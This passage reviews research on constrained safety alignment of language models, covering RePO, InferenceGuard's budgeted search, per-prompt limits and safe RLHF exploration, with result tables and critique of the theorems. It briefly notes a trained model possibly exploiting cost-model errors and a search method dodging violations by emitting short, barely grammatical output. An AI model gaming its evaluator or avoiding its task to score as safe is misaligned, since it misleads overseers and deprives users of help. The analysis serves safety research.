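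In each round, RePO generates a batch of responses and divides it into safe and unsafe ones. Safe responses contribute only their PPO objective for helpfulness, L_R. Unsafe ones contribute

(L_R − λ·L_C) / (1 + λ),

where L_C is the corresponding objective for cost. With λ = 4, helpfulness gets 20% of the weight on an unsafe response and cost gets 80%. Peng and colleagues sort the responses by their total cost because PPO works with advantages, which only compare an action with the policy's usual behavior. A response can be less harmful than usual and still be unsafe.

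After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the mean rectified cost. It can never fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it. They prove that the uncapped problem, in which λ can grow without limit, is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. With a finite λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × exp((R − λ·max(C, 0)) / β).

A harmful response becomes less likely as λ grows, but its probability never reaches zero if the starting model could produce it.

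Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, for safety and helpfulness in turn. Both baselines limit the expected cost. The table gives results for two small language models after training:

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
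| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

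On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's mean cost was far below the limit of zero, but 23% of its responses exceeded the limit. RePO reduced this share to 8.5%. The Llama comparison is cleaner than the Alpaca one because Peng and colleagues trained all three Llama models themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used the baselines' published models.

RePO trained against the same cost model that scored the test responses, so the language model may have learned to exploit the cost model's errors. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe. RePO ranked first in both columns, but they are not directly comparable because GPT-4 judged a largely different set of prompts.

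Peng and colleagues also plotted the number of unsafe responses in each training batch, which is the number of trajectories that violated the constraint during learning. When training started from the model whose average cost was already below zero, the average-constrained method did not improve safety further, while the number of unsafe responses fell with RePO.

### Searching for a safe response without retraining

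*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends Sauté to text generation. Its method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and chooses among possible continuations as the model writes. The journal version is *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (2026).

A constraint tracker z plays the role of Sauté's safety state. It starts at the budget, which is 10 in the experiments, and falls as the text incurs cost. The search then works as follows:

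1. The model writes 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Each candidate with z above zero gets a score for helpfulness. The others get a large penalty.
3. The search keeps the best quarter and extends them by another 32 tokens, up to a total of 128.

For example, if the first block of a response has a cost of 4, the tracker falls to 6 (ignoring discounting). A continuation with a cost of 7 would lower it to −1 and receive the penalty, while one with a cost of 2 would lower it to 4 and remain a candidate.

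If every candidate fails, the model generates candidates once more. To make them different, the search bars each token from any position where it appeared in a failed candidate. If the second attempt also fails, the search continues with the unsafe candidates.

Some cost models can score only complete responses. For these, Ji and colleagues train a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal activations and the tracker as input. It predicts whether the budget will last to the end of the response and how helpful the response will be. They train it on five responses per prompt from the unmodified language model. The search accepts an unfinished candidate if the critic gives it more than a 50% chance of staying within budget, so it can accept one with a 40% chance of going over.

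### What the theorem assumes

Ji and colleagues' theorems closely follow Sauté's and make the same assumptions about costs and transitions, including that costs are never negative. The model's finite vocabulary replaces Sauté's compact set of actions. Ji and colleagues also assume that the language model's internal state preserves all the information that determines costs and transitions, so a policy that is optimal for the internal states is also optimal for the text.

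As with Sauté, the safety guarantee covers only an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem, and only if its expected cost is finite. (Ji and colleagues write that such a policy is safe with probability "approaching one", but their proof gives exactly one.)

The finite-cost condition is easier to meet for text than for a robot in a strong wind. Adding a token always has the same result, so the policy needs only one response within budget for each prompt, and a refusal will often do. A search can also discard a harmful draft before anyone reads it. A program could check the finished response and replace it with a fixed refusal if it is over budget. Every response would then be within budget according to the cost model, as long as the refusal is. InferenceGuard instead returns the best candidate it has found, even if all of them are over budget.

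### Measured safety rates

Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset. The table gives the share of responses within the budget of 10 and the mean reward for helpfulness. The beam searches and InferenceGuard all used 128 candidates. ARGS, an earlier method, chooses one token at a time, guided here by the cost model.

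| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| ARGS with cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, safety state | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

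On Alpaca, most of InferenceGuard's improvement over beam search with a safety state probably comes from the second attempt with barred tokens. Doubling the candidates in that beam search raised its safety rate only to 61.8% and made it slower than InferenceGuard. The critic added about three percentage points. With the critic, a response took 71 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds without any search.

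ARGS is another example of how an agent can avoid violations by not doing its task. Nearly all its Beaver responses were within budget, but its responses were mostly very short, and the printed samples are barely grammatical.

The test set has 3,400 prompts, so by the rule of three, the 100% result on Beaver is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.09% on similar prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

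### Why a safety theorem allows unsafe responses

The theorem applies to an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty. InferenceGuard only approximates such a policy with a limited search, so its 91% on Alpaca doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose that 1% of a model's continuations of some prompt are safe. Then all 128 independent candidates are unsafe 28% of the time, and two rounds both fail about 8% of the time, or less often if barring tokens helps. A model with safety training produces more safe candidates, which is probably why the same search does better on Beaver. The critic can also mispredict how an unfinished response will end.

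Errors in the cost model are harder to detect because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model for the search and the evaluation. Suppose that all 128 candidates are harmful and the cost model wrongly passes 2% of harmful texts. The chance that it passes at least one candidate is then

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%.

The search would choose a candidate that passed, because all the others are penalized, and the evaluation would count it as safe. A larger search makes this mistake more likely. Even a perfect search with a perfect critic would therefore guarantee only a low modeled cost, and people could still find the response harmful.

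The reported costs also fit poorly with the assumption that costs are never negative. Without any search, Alpaca's responses had a mean cost of 1.33, but 70.5% of them had costs above 10. If no cost were negative, Markov's inequality would allow at most about 13% of responses to exceed 10 with that mean. Either the reported mean measures something other than the total that counts against the budget, or some costs are negative. Negative costs would let harmless passages restore budget that harmful ones had used, and the theorem would not apply as stated.

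### Limits on each prompt and on each training policy

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged, but it limits only the expected cost. Two other papers from 2026 apply stricter limits during training. One applies its limit to each prompt, and the other to each policy that the training procedure runs.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, train small language models on fixed examples. Their safety task sets a minimum probability of a refusal for every harmful prompt and a maximum for every harmless one. This works like a separate chance constraint for each prompt. If the minimum were 95%, up to 5% of the responses to any harmful prompt could still be something else.

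Safe RLHF uses one weight λ for the average cost, while Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own weight. An example's weight rises as long as the model violates that example's constraint, so easy examples can't compensate for a difficult one. Some constraints may be impossible to meet without badly hurting the model's other abilities, so the method can relax the limit for an example by an amount u. This adds a penalty of β·u², averaged over the examples, where a larger β penalizes relaxation more heavily. Exceeding a limit by 2 then adds four times the penalty of exceeding it by 1.

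Hounie and colleagues found that this reduced the largest violations while largely preserving performance. They measured violations in the trained models. Training on fixed examples doesn't require the model to generate responses, so there are no training trajectories to count.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses violations during training by requiring every policy that generates training responses to satisfy the average constraint. This includes the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries in order to estimate how to update the main one. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters because people may inspect, evaluate or deploy a model from the middle of a training run.

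Their method starts from a model that is already safe on average and maximizes

V_R + η·log(m),

where V_R is the expected helpfulness, m is the margin by which the policy satisfies the constraint, and η is a small constant. The effective weight on safety is η/m, so it grows a hundredfold when the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.01. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin and limits each update so that it uses up at most half of it. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy in the whole run breaks the constraint. The proof requires, among other things, that near the limit there is always some change to the policy that increases the margin.

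The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and adjusted only eight parameters to keep the computation manageable. Simulated evaluators based on the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models replaced human evaluators. Over 300 updates with three seeds, 43.5% of the policies from a Lagrangian-type baseline violated the average constraint, while none from the new method did. The new method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and the baseline reached 2.94. The baseline's safe policies averaged 2.86, so a developer who cared only about the final model could have picked one of those.

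The 43.5% is a share of policies, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 460,000 responses in a run of this size were harmful.
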